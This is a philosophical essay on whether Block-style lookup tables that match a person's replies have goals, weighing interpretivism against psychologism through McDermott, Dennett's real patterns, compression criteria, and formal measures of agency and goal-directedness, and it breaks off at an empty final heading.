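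A branching diagram of histories is not a sign of mindlessness either. Any computer that runs for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, and a complex program almost never returns to an earlier one, so a complete diagram of what it might do is also an enormous tree. The fourteen histories describe the original savings program as accurately as they describe the table. The table might be mindless because of how it gets from a history to a reply. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson object separately that the table's earlier states play the wrong part in causing its later ones.

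### Goals that reach beyond the hour

McDermott says that a complete model of Aunt Bertha would have to include her long-term goals, desires and hopes, but leaves them out because only an hour of typing matters for the test. She has set aside her other goals for that hour, not knowing it is her last. She can still talk about her hopes if the judge asks.

This simplification weakens an argument about intelligence only slightly, since an hour's conversation is long enough for someone to show that they can think. It weakens an argument about goals more, because a goal can concern what happens after the conversation ends. For example, an adviser may want her client to be out of debt next year. McDermott's result applies directly only to what she says about that goal and to what she wants from the conversation itself, such as making the client laugh.

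An interpretivist could try to repair this by making the table larger. McDermott's proof doesn't depend on the one-hour limit, so the same steps could produce a table that covers thirty years of advice. If Clara acts only by typing, her wish to see her client out of debt would affect many of the replies. But attributing goals to the larger table still raises a problem that attributing intelligence to it does not.

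Suppose engineers build accurate models of both Clara and Irene, who imitates Clara perfectly because she plans to rob the clients once the advice period ends. The two models give the same reply to every history, so the compiler can turn both into the same table. If every step preserved goals, this one table would have both Clara's goals and Irene's. Intelligence raises no similar conflict, because both women are intelligent.

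McDermott could say that Irene's plan drops out because it never affects what the model types. Compilers routinely delete instructions that have no effect on the result, which programmers call dead code. But if the compiler can delete Irene's plan without changing any reply, then a meaning-preserving step can remove a goal, and it might remove Clara's concern too. The interpretivist will reply that Clara's concern survives because the pattern of kind replies survives. That would follow if having a goal meant showing the right pattern, but this is the view the argument was supposed to support.

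### A table that nobody made

Dennett's defense of stored answers does not apply to a table with no author, which he treats as a mere logical possibility. If a table identical to Clara's arose by chance, nobody's foresight would explain its advice.

McDermott considers all the tables that could arise by accident. One would print a proof or a counterexample for any mathematical conjecture a judge could reasonably type, and another would compose symphonies in the style of Mozart, but nearly all the rest would print gibberish. McDermott holds that most accidental tables would have no mental states, and doubts that even the mathematical one could pass for a person. But McDermott asks how anyone could rule out that an accidental table, if it can pass the Turing test, is an extremely optimized version of a respectable model of a mind.

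The answer depends on what "version" means. A compiler could have produced the accidental table from a model, though none did, and it could have done so from more than one model. For example, a different savings program stores no target and no balance. It starts with the number 20, subtracts 10 for "saved", adds 10 for "spent", and prints what is left, or "You have enough" if nothing is. Unrolling it gives the same fourteen entries. If those entries arose by chance, nothing would make them a version of the program with a target rather than the one without. The accidental table is sure to share only its replies with either program.

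McDermott's argument therefore gives an interpretivist only limited support. If Clara's table has goals and the chance table lacks them, then goals depend on a table's history rather than its behavior. If both tables have goals, then a table can have them without being derived from a working mind, and the interpretivist must defend the claim that the right behavior is enough without appealing to that derivation.

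### Ben-Yami's objection

Ben-Yami argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its processing. The reason, given in the interview with Marshall, is that the machine can only reproduce answers that someone gave it in advance. If its programmers had provided unintelligent answers, it would answer unintelligently. Ben-Yami counts this as a fact about the machine's behavior that the judge overlooks. On this view, Block's example supports a form of behaviorism, and *Behaviorism and psychologism* quotes Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

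The objection is at least as appealing for goals. If Irene had filled the table with cruel replies, it would have given them just as it gives kind ones, whereas Clara would refuse to read out a script of cruel advice. So Clara and her table do seem to differ in what they would do, and an interpretivist might use this difference to deny that the table is kind without mentioning its internal workings.

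But nothing a client could type would reveal this difference, because the table matches Clara in every possible conversation, including those in which the client asks her to be cruel. The difference appears only if someone changes the stored entries. Ben-Yami can allow for this, because the position defended in the interview is not strict behaviorism. On that position, what someone thinks or wants depends on what people can observe in public, which includes behavior but also events such as a programmer filling in a table. The interpretivist's sufficiency claim is narrower, because it concerns what a system would do given different inputs. To use Ben-Yami's answer, the interpretivist would have to count loading the table as one of the system's inputs.

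If loading the table counts as an input, it is hard to say why brain surgery does not. A surgeon could rewire Clara's brain to make her cruel or make her talk nonsense, and no one would conclude that she had never been kind or intelligent. Ben-Yami would presumably say that the surgeon changes Clara herself, while the programmer only gives the table different answers to repeat. The distinction is natural, but the table consists of almost nothing except its answers, so replacing them changes it about as thoroughly as surgery could change Clara. The two cases seem different because Clara produces her answers and the table only stores them, which is a difference in processing, as Block said.

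## What the table would do in other circumstances

The argument against interpretivism begins with the premise that Clara's table behaves ideally in every situation. Up to now, a situation has been a conversation that some client could have with the table before its time runs out. But interpretivists attribute goals partly because of what a system would do in circumstances that never arise, and these include more than other conversations:

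- The client could send different messages within the time limit.
- The conversation could continue past the limit.
- Someone could change a part of the machine and see which replies change with it. This is an internal intervention.

If Clara would behave differently from her table in any of these circumstances, an interpretivist might be able to explain why only Clara has the goals.

### Different messages

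Asking how an ordinary chatbot would have answered a different message is useful, but the table has an entry for every message the client could have sent. Block already grants that the table can match a person's answers to these messages, so an interpretivist who appeals only to different messages has found no difference between the table and a person.

The match depends on what counts as an input. McDermott imagines a judge who types the same line twice, once slowly and once quickly, and asks which was which. A table that records only the words cannot distinguish the two. McDermott avoids the problem by having each message arrive all at once. The programmers could instead have the table record the timing of every keystroke, but this would make it enormously larger. A kind adviser might notice that a client hesitated before mentioning a debt, so if Clara can see such pauses, her table must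 have entries for them.

McDermott also requires that the judges not compare notes, because two judges who sent the same messages would get identical replies. If the table restarted for each conversation, its replies to a client who came back the next day would not reflect the earlier conversation. McDermott answers that any physical system would repeat itself if someone could reset it, and that a series of interviews can be treated as a single long one. Clara's table would then need keys that cover everything her clients ever send and a time limit as long as her career.

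### After the time runs out

The table always has a time limit, however long, and McDermott considers this essential to the thought experiment. Block discusses the objection that a fair test would last for a random length of time, so that the programmers could not prepare for all of it. He replies that people have limits too. Even with twelve hours between question and answer for eating and sleeping, few people could get through a test of ninety years, and nobody could get through one of five hundred. If medicine removed every upper limit on human life, accidents would still kill people eventually. Programmers could make each table last as long as the median person, and the median table would then do as well as that person.

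A more careful objector might compare the table with an idealized person. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky say that people can understand sentences of any length, although boredom, limited memory and death stop them from doing so in practice. In the same sense, a person could presumably keep up a conversation of any length, and the table could not. Block agrees, but thinks that the objector has conceded his point. To describe the idealized person, the objector has to imagine a language mechanism with unlimited memory, a lasting motive to reply sensibly, and no interference from the emotions. A behaviorist cannot use such claims about the parts of a mind. Some of them may not even make sense, since memory and language may be too closely connected for anyone to enlarge one without changing the other.

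The objector could try to avoid talking about mechanisms by supposing only that people never die naturally. There would then be no upper limit on how long a person could converse, while every table would still have a last entry. Block answers that the length of a conversation also depends on how the mind works. If people cannot erase their long-term memories, those memories will eventually fill up and normal conversation will stop. Creatures that went senile within two hundred years because their memories filled up could still be intelligent until then.

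Block also describes two ways the table could keep conversing indefinitely. If people can remember at most two hundred years of conversation, the programmers could join the end of each string to its beginning after a thousand years, and nobody would notice the repetition. Alternatively, they could keep adding to the strings while the machine is running, reusing the tape it has already passed. They never see the judge's messages, so the machine still produces the replies. Because it is logically possible for the strings to keep growing even without programmers, Block concludes that the capacity to converse forever would not be enough for intelligence either.

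These replies work at least as well for goals. When Clara's table runs out of entries, her client gets no more advice, but the same would happen if Clara died. A living Clara would have answered one more message that evening, but the programmers can remove that difference by adding one more layer of entries. It is hard to believe that the extra layer would give the machine a goal it had lacked.

### A courier on a grid

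A small example makes the effects of an internal intervention easier to see. A courier robot moves around a 10 by 10 grid, one cell north, south, east or west at a time. Each morning it receives an order that names its target cell. If the map never changes, a programmer can store the right step for every pair of current cell and target in a table. Each of the 100 cells has 99 possible targets, so the table needs 9,900 entries.

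The grid has 90 passages between cells that are side by side and 90 between cells that are one above the other. Suppose that each of these 180 passages may be open or shut, and that the courier receives a map with its order. There are 2¹⁸⁰ possible maps, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. A table for all of them needs about 1.5 × 10⁵⁸ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A short planning program can handle every map:

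1. Write 0 in the target cell.
2. Write 1 in every cell that an open passage connects to the target, then 2 in every unnumbered cell that an open passage connects to a 1, and so on.
3. Move through an open passage to a cell with a lower number than the current one.

If the programmer copies the planner's choices into the giant table, nobody can tell from the courier's behavior, on any order or map, whether the planner or the table controls it.

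A technician who can alter the machines will see a difference. Suppose every passage is open and the courier has been ordered to the northeast corner. The technician changes one table entry so that the courier steps west instead of east from a cell near the middle. If the entry for the cell to the west still sends it east, the courier will go back and forth between the two cells until someone stops it. Trips that don't pass through the altered cell don't change.

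The technician then changes the planner's stored target from the northeast corner to the southwest corner. In each of the other 98 cells, the courier now steps south or west instead of north or east, and every step brings it closer to the new target. To redirect the courier by editing table entries, the technician would have to rewrite about a hundred of them for this map alone and work out the right step for each.

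The comparison somewhat understates what the table can do, because the machine that uses it must also keep a record of the day's order. If the technician changes that record, the machine will use a different group of entries and the courier will go to the new target just as smoothly. But the order came from outside, and it does not explain why the courier goes toward the cell in its order rather than away from it. In the planner, this depends on the word "lower" in step 3. If the technician changes it to "higher", the courier will move away from its target on every map. Nothing in the table corresponds to that word, so the technician would have to change the entries one by one.

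If a technician changed the record of what a client had said, Clara's table would likewise give advice that suited the altered message, and the advice would be just as kind. To make the table unkind, the technician would have to rewrite its replies one by one, and each new reply would affect only the clients who reached that exact point in a conversation. If Clara herself stopped caring about her clients, her advice would probably change in many conversations at once. Researchers look for a similarly broad change when they retrain a language model on one narrow task and check whether its behavior changes elsewhere.

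Passing the test may show only a very simple kind of goal. A thermostat passes because turning its dial changes when it switches on the heating, whatever the weather. A system that has a goal could also fail the test because no single part controls that goal. Clara's kindness, for example, may depend on many parts of her brain, and a surgeon who altered any one of them might only confuse her.

### Earlier states and later ones

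In a related objection that McDermott quotes, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that the state governing the table's early responses "plays the wrong kind of role" in causing the state that governs its later ones. Suppose a client's first message leads Clara to conclude he is hiding a gambling debt. Her memory of this conclusion affects what she says for the rest of the conversation. In the table, the first message only helps select later entries.

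McDermott replies that the role differs in detail but not "in kind" from the role that states play in an ordinary program. He argues, in part, that a branching tree of conversations does not show how a machine gets from one point to the next. A machine needs only about 60,000 bits to keep track of its place in Aunt Bertha's tree. Those bits could record facts, such as that Bertha is married, the topic is the weather and the other person is called Pradeep, and the machine could use these facts to work out its next state. Such a machine would follow the tree exactly, and its earlier states would affect its later ones much as a person's do.

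This shows that some machines that follow the tree are not trivial, but Block's machine simply looks up its replies. For Block's machine, McDermott relies on the compiler, which turns a model of Bertha into a table through steps that never change a reply.

McDermott is right that early messages affect later replies in both machines. If a technician replaced the client's first message in the table's record, all the later replies would change to suit it. But in a model of Clara, the technician could also leave the message alone and change only what the model concluded from it. If the technician removed the model's suspicion of a gambling debt, its later advice would differ. The table has no such conclusion to change, and Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson can point to this as the difference in kind, since they hold that a person's later beliefs depend partly on what the person has worked out in the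 meantime.

### Systems that would adapt

One definition of an agent seems to exclude lookup tables without mentioning beliefs or representations. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

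The paper's main example is a mouse on a strip of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and can choose left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If experimenters instead usually put the cheese on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also change its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

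The same method can show which outcome the mouse is after. If the experimenters make sure that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Advisers could be studied in the same way. If a firm paid the same bonus whether or not its clients did well, an adviser who wanted only the bonus would stop adjusting her advice to what helps them, while Clara would continue to do so.

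Whether a table passes this test depends on whether its inputs reflect the change. The courier's 9,900-entry table covers one map, so if someone shuts a passage, it will keep sending the courier into the closed door. The giant table receives the new map and sends the courier around. Clara's table covers whole histories, so if gentle advice stopped working and her clients said so, it would give the replies Clara would give after hearing this. The table's entries stay the same throughout, but this doesn't show that its policy is more fixed than the mouse's, because a complete list of what the mouse would do after every possible series of trials would also stay the same. When the inputs reflect the change, this is another test of how a system responds to different inputs, and Clara's table passes it by construction.

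Kenton and colleagues also consider systems that cannot learn of the change. A thermostat will not adapt if someone converts its heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the policy is frozen once training ends and only retraining would change it.

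The three identical tables get different results if we include the process that created each one. Clara would have written different entries if kind advice did not help her clients, and Irene would have if it did not win their trust. No process would have adapted the chance table to different circumstances. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them, and this seems right about thermostats. But an interpretivist who judges by the finished system's behavior cannot use the creation process to distinguish the three tables.

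### A world model that nothing consults

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently general agent can recover a world model from it, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state of the environment leads to each possible next state. This result seems to help the interpretivist, because it derives something about a system's knowledge from its behavior alone.

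A more versatile courier illustrates the method. Suppose that one passage sticks, so the courier gets through on only 70 percent of its attempts. A researcher who doesn't know this figure tells the courier to try the passage 100 times and to get through either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The courier commits to one of these goals with its first step, going north for "at most *r*" or east for "more than *r*". When *r* is 20, a good courier goes east, because it will almost certainly get through more than 20 times. When *r* is 95, it goes north. As the researcher raises *r*, the courier switches from east to north at about 70, so the researcher can infer that its chance of getting through on each attempt is about 70 percent.

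A real agent will make mistakes, so the theorem includes a margin of error. Suppose the agent can pursue any goal with up to *n* stages, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the estimate will be wrong by at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 for goals of 101 stages and about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 stages. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as they learned to handle longer goals.

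The proof assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same circumstances and can observe the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The courier's grid, with 100 cells and four directions, has more than 10⁴⁸⁰ such goals with just two stages, so a table with an entry for each could not exist.

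The theorem does not depend on how an agent works, so it applies to a sufficiently general table. That table would contain a world model, but only in the sense that someone could recover one by querying it. The entries that reveal the sticking passage would only be "east" for values of *r* below about 70 and "north" for higher ones. A researcher can infer the probability from these entries, but nothing in the table uses it to choose a step. Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but does not show that the agent uses that model to plan, or what the agent knows. Cifuentes points out that in the partly observed case an agent can do as well as possible at these goals by choosing its first step correctly and then moving at random. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous,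 and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing one.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the very next step. Such an agent can act perfectly if it knows which action is best, and its choices need not reveal any of the probabilities. So a table of excellent single replies may not contain even an implicit model of what happens to clients later.

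The method requires the researcher to tell the agent which goal to pursue, so it does not discover goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is the separate problem of inferring an agent's goal from its policy and a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues report that researchers can fully solve it only if they know how the agent would behave in several environments. If a courier always goes east along a single corridor, it may be heading for the east end or avoiding the west end, and researchers would need to know its moves on other maps to tell which. Those moves still would not tell them whether the courier is a planner or a lookup table that makes the same moves as the planner on every map.

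### Whether interventions count as behavior

Clara and her table would behave differently after some internal interventions, so an interpretivist might count this behavior as part of a system's potential behavior. What a machine would do if someone altered it is still something it would do. But this concedes psychologism about goals, just as the condition about exponential explosion did. It is also hard to see which interventions the interpretivist could exclude, because almost any fact about a mechanism is also a fact about what would happen if someone changed one of its parts. A theory that counts all such facts is close to functionalism.

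The interpretivist would also have to say which alterations matter. Block remarks in a footnote that Jimmy Carter doesn't have the capacity to bear children just because surgeons could conceivably have given him a womb. Likewise, filling Clara's table with cruel replies would not show that it had been cruel before. The particular things a machine does after an alteration matter less than how much of its behavior one small change redirects and whether the new behavior serves a single goal.

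Lewis could accept this more easily than some other interpretivists, because he already takes the causes inside a person into account, and internal interventions would give him more evidence. Dennett's remark about a brain full of sawdust is also consistent with it, but he would have to add a condition to his claim that being predictable from the intentional stance is enough for belief. That condition would still be weaker than Fodor's, because the interpreter would not have to find a sentence in the machine that states its goal.

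Some researchers use a similar method to test for world models. They alter what they take to be an agent's internal picture of the world, and conclude that the agent has a world model if its behavior changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circularity, because requiring an agent to behave well after such alterations comes close to assuming that it has a causal model of the world. The test for goals is less open to this objection as long as the alteration is small and the experiment can fail, as it did when the technician changed one entry in the courier's table. If the technician instead rewrites a hundred entries to suit a new target, the courier's moves will fit together only because the technician planned the route.

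## Goals as compressed descriptions of behavior

The argument against interpretivism assumes that an interpretivist has to credit Clara's table with goals. One could object that the table's replies are just a very long list, and that the best interpretation of a list assigns it no goals. Whether this objection works depends on what makes an interpretation correct. Dennett's *Real Patterns* gives the most exact answer. It treats beliefs and goals as patterns in what a system does, and counts a pattern in some data as real if the data can be described in fewer bits than it takes to list them.

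### Bars and noise

Dennett introduces the idea with six pictures that he calls frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row in alternating groups of ten black and ten white dots, which made five black bars, and then added random noise. One frame has almost no noise, while another has so much that nobody could see the bars.

The simplest way to send someone a frame is to give the color of each dot. This takes 900 bits and works for any frame. The sender can often use fewer bits by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. If 1 percent of the dots don't fit the bars, there are about nine exceptions, and giving their positions takes 10 bits each, or about 90 altogether. An ideal code is slightly shorter. It goes through the dots in order, using very few bits for those that fit the bars and more for those that don't. If a fraction *p* of the dots are exceptions,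 a dot that fits takes −log₂(1 − *p*) bits and an exception takes −log₂ *p* bits.

| Noise | Bits for dots that fit | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 60 | 73 |
| 25% | 280 | 450 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 450 | 900 |

The sender also needs a few dozen bits to describe the bars, so using them saves about 800 bits in the cleanest case and over 100 when a quarter of the dots are wrong. At 50 percent noise, describing the bars only makes the message longer. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reports a similar test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who compressed six 65-kilobyte images of a checkerboard, each noisier than the last. The compressed files took up 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

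A short description counts only if it belongs to a general system. Someone could send a frame as the letter "D", but only to a person who already had a list of named frames. A system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long. The pattern doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. If someone converted the dots into a string of digits, people would probably no longer see the bars, but the shorter description would still exist.

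### A chess player made of dots

Dennett extends the argument from dot patterns to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Small groups of cells can behave like objects. For example, a "glider" of five cells travels diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it.

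A general-purpose computer can be built out of such parts. William Poundstone estimated that a version that could also copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen 3 kilometers wide if each cell were a millimeter across. This computer could play chess. To predict its next move, someone could apply the rule to trillions of cells for a few hundred thousand ticks, or just work out the best move. The second method requires a key that says which groups of cells stand for which moves. It will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. But it saves so much work that Dennett considers the pattern as real as the bars.

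The comparison with the bars is imperfect. Someone who knows the bars and the exceptions can redraw the frame exactly, but someone who knows that the computer wants checkmate can infer something about its moves and almost nothing about its cells. Millhouse's *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data science undermines Dennett's case for treating a simple high-level model as a compressed record of a system's detailed behavior.

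Suppose a second arrangement of cells plays exactly the same moves by looking them up. The description "it wants checkmate" fits its moves just as well, although it has far more cells and they are arranged quite differently. So one might hope for a short description of two different things, what a machine does and the machine itself. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, reads Dennett as saying that beliefs are patterns in a system's "behavioral dispositions", meaning what it does and would do.

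### The courier in bits

The courier robot shows how large the difference between the two can be. Its table stores one of four steps for each of 9,900 pairs of current cell and target. Each step takes 2 bits, so listing the table takes 19,800 bits. Suppose that every passage is open and that the courier always corrects its column before its row. If *x* and *y* are its own column and row, and *a* and *b* are the target's, one line replaces the whole list:

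```
E if x<a else W if x>a else N if y<b else S
```

The line has 43 characters. At 8 bits per character it takes 344 bits, less than 2 percent of the list.

Part of this saving comes from the courier's habit of correcting its column first, which has nothing to do with its goal. Suppose instead that the programmer tossed a coin whenever two steps were equally good. For the 1,800 pairs in which the target is in the courier's row or column, only one step is best. For the other 8,100, two steps are equally good, and recording the result of the toss takes 1 bit per pair. The description now needs roughly 8,500 bits, which is still less than half the length of the list.

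The goal of reaching the target is therefore, by Dennett's criterion, a real pattern in the courier's moves. It is equally real when the courier uses the table, because the moves are the same. The table corresponds to the dot-by-dot record of a frame, and the picture still has its bars when it is stored that way.

Clara's table must contain a pattern too. Clara produces the same replies with an ordinary human brain, so a complete description of her would be vastly shorter than a table with more than 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. That description would include everything else about her as well, so its shortness alone doesn't single out her goals. But leaving out her concern for clients would make the description longer, because one would have to explain separately why she warns one client about the interest on a loan and asks another what his brother needs the money for. The table that arose by chance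 has identical entries, so it contains the same pattern.

Dennett does consider different mechanisms that produce the same pattern. In a second set of frames, the black dots start out loosely scattered around five columns. A program then repeatedly picks a vertical strip three dots high at random and gives all three dots the color of the majority. Sharp bars gradually appear, although no instruction specifies where their edges should be. Dennett holds that it can be rational to ignore good evidence about which process made a frame and just describe the bars. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to describe or predict the dots, but it doesn't establish that two machines with the same pattern in their behavior have the same goals.

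Wallace's version of the criterion puts more weight on explanation. It counts a pattern as real if theories that include it predict reliably and have explanatory power. An interpretivist could try to argue from this that the chance table has no goals, since nobody's goal explains why its entries are as they are. But the pattern does explain some things about the table, such as why its clients tend to get out of debt. And if the interpretivist requires an explanation of the entries, whether the table has goals will again depend on its history.

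### Requiring the machine to compress

An interpretivist could require the machine, as well as its behavior, to have a short description. In 1997 and 1998 David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed a requirement of this kind for the Turing test. As McDermott summarizes it, a program must be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world. Block's machine does not meet this requirement.

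The requirement has to be relative to how much the program does, or it won't exclude the courier's table. A file of 19,800 bits is tiny for any modern chip, but it is as long as the list of moves it produces, while the one-line rule is almost sixty times shorter.

However, no sharp boundary separates such a table from a rule. A programmer could shrink the table by merging all the entries that store the same step. This leaves 4,500 pairs for east, 4,500 for west, 450 for north and 450 for south, and the one-line rule is the shortest description of which pairs belong to which group. Compression also isn't enough for a goal, because the pocket calculator's behavior can be compressed too, and the calculator has no goal.

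Millhouse objects to the data that Dennett's criterion uses. Two algorithms that always give the same outputs for the same inputs produce identical data, so no description of the data can show which one a machine is running. In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2022) therefore proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having it. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be enough to translate the system's physical states into the states that the pattern describes. Millhouse had already ranked rival interpretations of a machine by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces each one, in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*.

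The interpretation needs limits because people can find almost anything with a complicated enough one. With a long enough key, someone could read a game of chess into the vibrations of a rock. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of Millhouse's work mentions researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective. They meant this as a warning about how much such results depend on interpretation.

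According to passages that Geometry Matters quotes, an interpretation is simpler when the physical states that stand for one state of the model resemble each other and differ from those that stand for other states. The courier's planner does well by this standard. It numbers the cells by their distance from the target, so whenever the target is three steps away, the courier's current cell contains the number 3. In the table for the open grid, 856 entries are for targets three steps away. They are scattered through the table and include all four directions, and nothing marks them as a group. An interpreter can pick them out only by calculating the distances, which the machine never does. If passages in the grid can be shut, the interpreter needs the entire planning program to calculate them.

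The interpretation would have to be far longer for Clara's table. An interpreter would need something close to a working model of Clara to say which entries should be interpreted as suspicion that a client is hiding a gambling debt.

A fixed limit on length might exclude Clara's table but not the courier's, because the courier's planning program is short and an interpretation that includes it is still short. It would be better to compare the length of the interpretation with the length of the process it is supposed to find. If the two lengths are about the same, the interpreter has supplied the process and found little of it in the machine.

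The more serious difficulty is deciding which pattern to look for. If having a goal is only a pattern in the courier's moves, the interpretation has to record only which way the wheels turn, and the table passes easily. The table fails only if having a goal requires inner states, such as a record of how far away the target is. Functionalists would accept that requirement, but Dennett would need another argument for it, because he compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which a bird's wings follow although nothing in the bird represents them.

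### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who places himself in Dennett's camp, proposes a stricter rule for attributing goals that still relies on behavior. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) argues that goals are legitimate explanations only if they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, so it adds nothing to say that the creature wants food. Another animal might find food in many ways, after many different sights and smells. Each time, it does something that would probably get it food if its surroundings were as they seem, and this is what the episodes have in common.

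Bennett thinks this explains why it seems wrong to say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. The condition does not exclude the table, even though a single mechanism produces all its replies by finding the matching entry and printing it. Bennett is looking for a mechanical feature that the food-seeking episodes share with each other and not with the animal's other behavior. Looking up entries is not such a feature, because a table of insults works the same way. The only thing that distinguishes Clara's entries as a group is that each one helps the client.

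The condition is therefore easier for Clara's table to meet than for the courier on an open grid, where four simple triggers, such as "if the target is to the east, go east", cover all of its behavior. A courier that can handle shut passages meets it more easily than the open-grid courier, because a target to the east may then require a step in any direction, depending on the map.

Bennett also rejects Dennett's view that what an animal wants depends partly on what evolution designed it to do. For Bennett, it depends on how the animal responds, or would respond, to its surroundings, and the animal's origins are irrelevant. By that reasoning, there is as much reason to attribute goals to the chance table as to Clara's. So all three tables still meet a condition that Bennett introduced to make Dennett's theory more discriminating.

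### Measuring how goal-directed a table is

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) also turns the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer can describe a system as a device, by giving its output for each input, or as an agent, by giving the function it tries to maximize. The observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them by Bayes' rule, based on how well each kind of description predicts what the system does. In the most general version, each extra bit in a description halves its initial weight.

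Their experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The triangle can be described as a device, which chooses each move from the cell in front of it and its own last move, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional mistakes. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the odds favor a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favor an agent by more than 900 to one. When it takes 66 steps to reach a blue balloon it could have reached in 36, the odds still favor an agent, by about 100,000 to one, because that balloon is hard to reach at all.

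The method uses only behavior, so a table that stores a planner's moves gets the same odds as the planner. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of result, and one of their examples is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move directly from the position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

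The odds also depend on which devices the observer considers. No device in the experiments could use its position on the grid, so the courier's table would not have been among them. If the observer allows every possible program, the devices include the planner itself. A description of an agent can still be shorter, because it only has to state a goal and the method supplies the planning, but only by about the length of the general program that turns goals into actions. For the courier on an open grid, the one-line rule is already so short that the two descriptions may be about equally long. Orseau and colleagues think the same is true of a thermostat.

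MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

max E[log *q*(choice) − log(1/*n*)],

where *E* is the average over what the system actually does. Each *q* is a prediction for one level of success at the goal, and apart from that level of success it is as random as possible. The maximum is over all levels, so a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed.

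In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Recording each choice takes 1 bit with a random guess and 0.72 bits with the best prediction based on wanting cheese, so the score is 0.28 bits. (They use natural logarithms, which make it 0.19.) A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum. The score is how many bits per choice the goal removes from the description of the mouse's behavior, so it directly measures a real pattern in Dennett's sense.

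MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system gets the maximum score if it always takes the uniquely best option. Their definition depends only on the probabilities of the system's choices, so a table that stores the best options also gets the maximum. On the courier's open grid, the goal of getting closer to the target saves 2 bits for each of the 1,800 pairs with one best step and 1 bit for each of the other 8,100. The total is 11,700 bits, or about 1.2 per step if every pair is equally likely, whether the courier plans its moves or looks them up.

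A system can score highly for a goal that it works against. A system that always takes the worst option for a goal is as easy to predict as one that always takes the best, so both get the maximum score. An adviser who reliably ruined her clients would score as highly for their welfare as Clara does. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance could fix this.

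The choice of what to measure matters even more for a machine that only produces text. Any system that always responds in the same way is perfectly directed at producing those responses, so even a table of gibberish would get the maximum score when measured against its own output. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful. To score Clara's table usefully, a researcher would have to look at something the text affects, such as how much the clients owe.

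Another of their experiments shows how hard it is to say exactly what a system's goal is. A simulated agent crosses a small grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the region from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because reaching it was easier and so gave less evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves. The agent went to the nearest squares of the region, and the goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the goal the researchers had set.

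*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticizes such measures for this reason. A tennis player may want to win a match, to win it by a certain margin or to win it quickly, and there is no general way to distinguish these goals by observing behavior. The paper concludes that goal-directedness is not an objective property and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too strong, because researchers choose which goals and outcomes to consider, but they do not choose how many bits each goal saves. Their choice can still cause them to miss a dangerous goal, since they may not think to measure the outcome the system is pursuing.

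### Two readings of the same record

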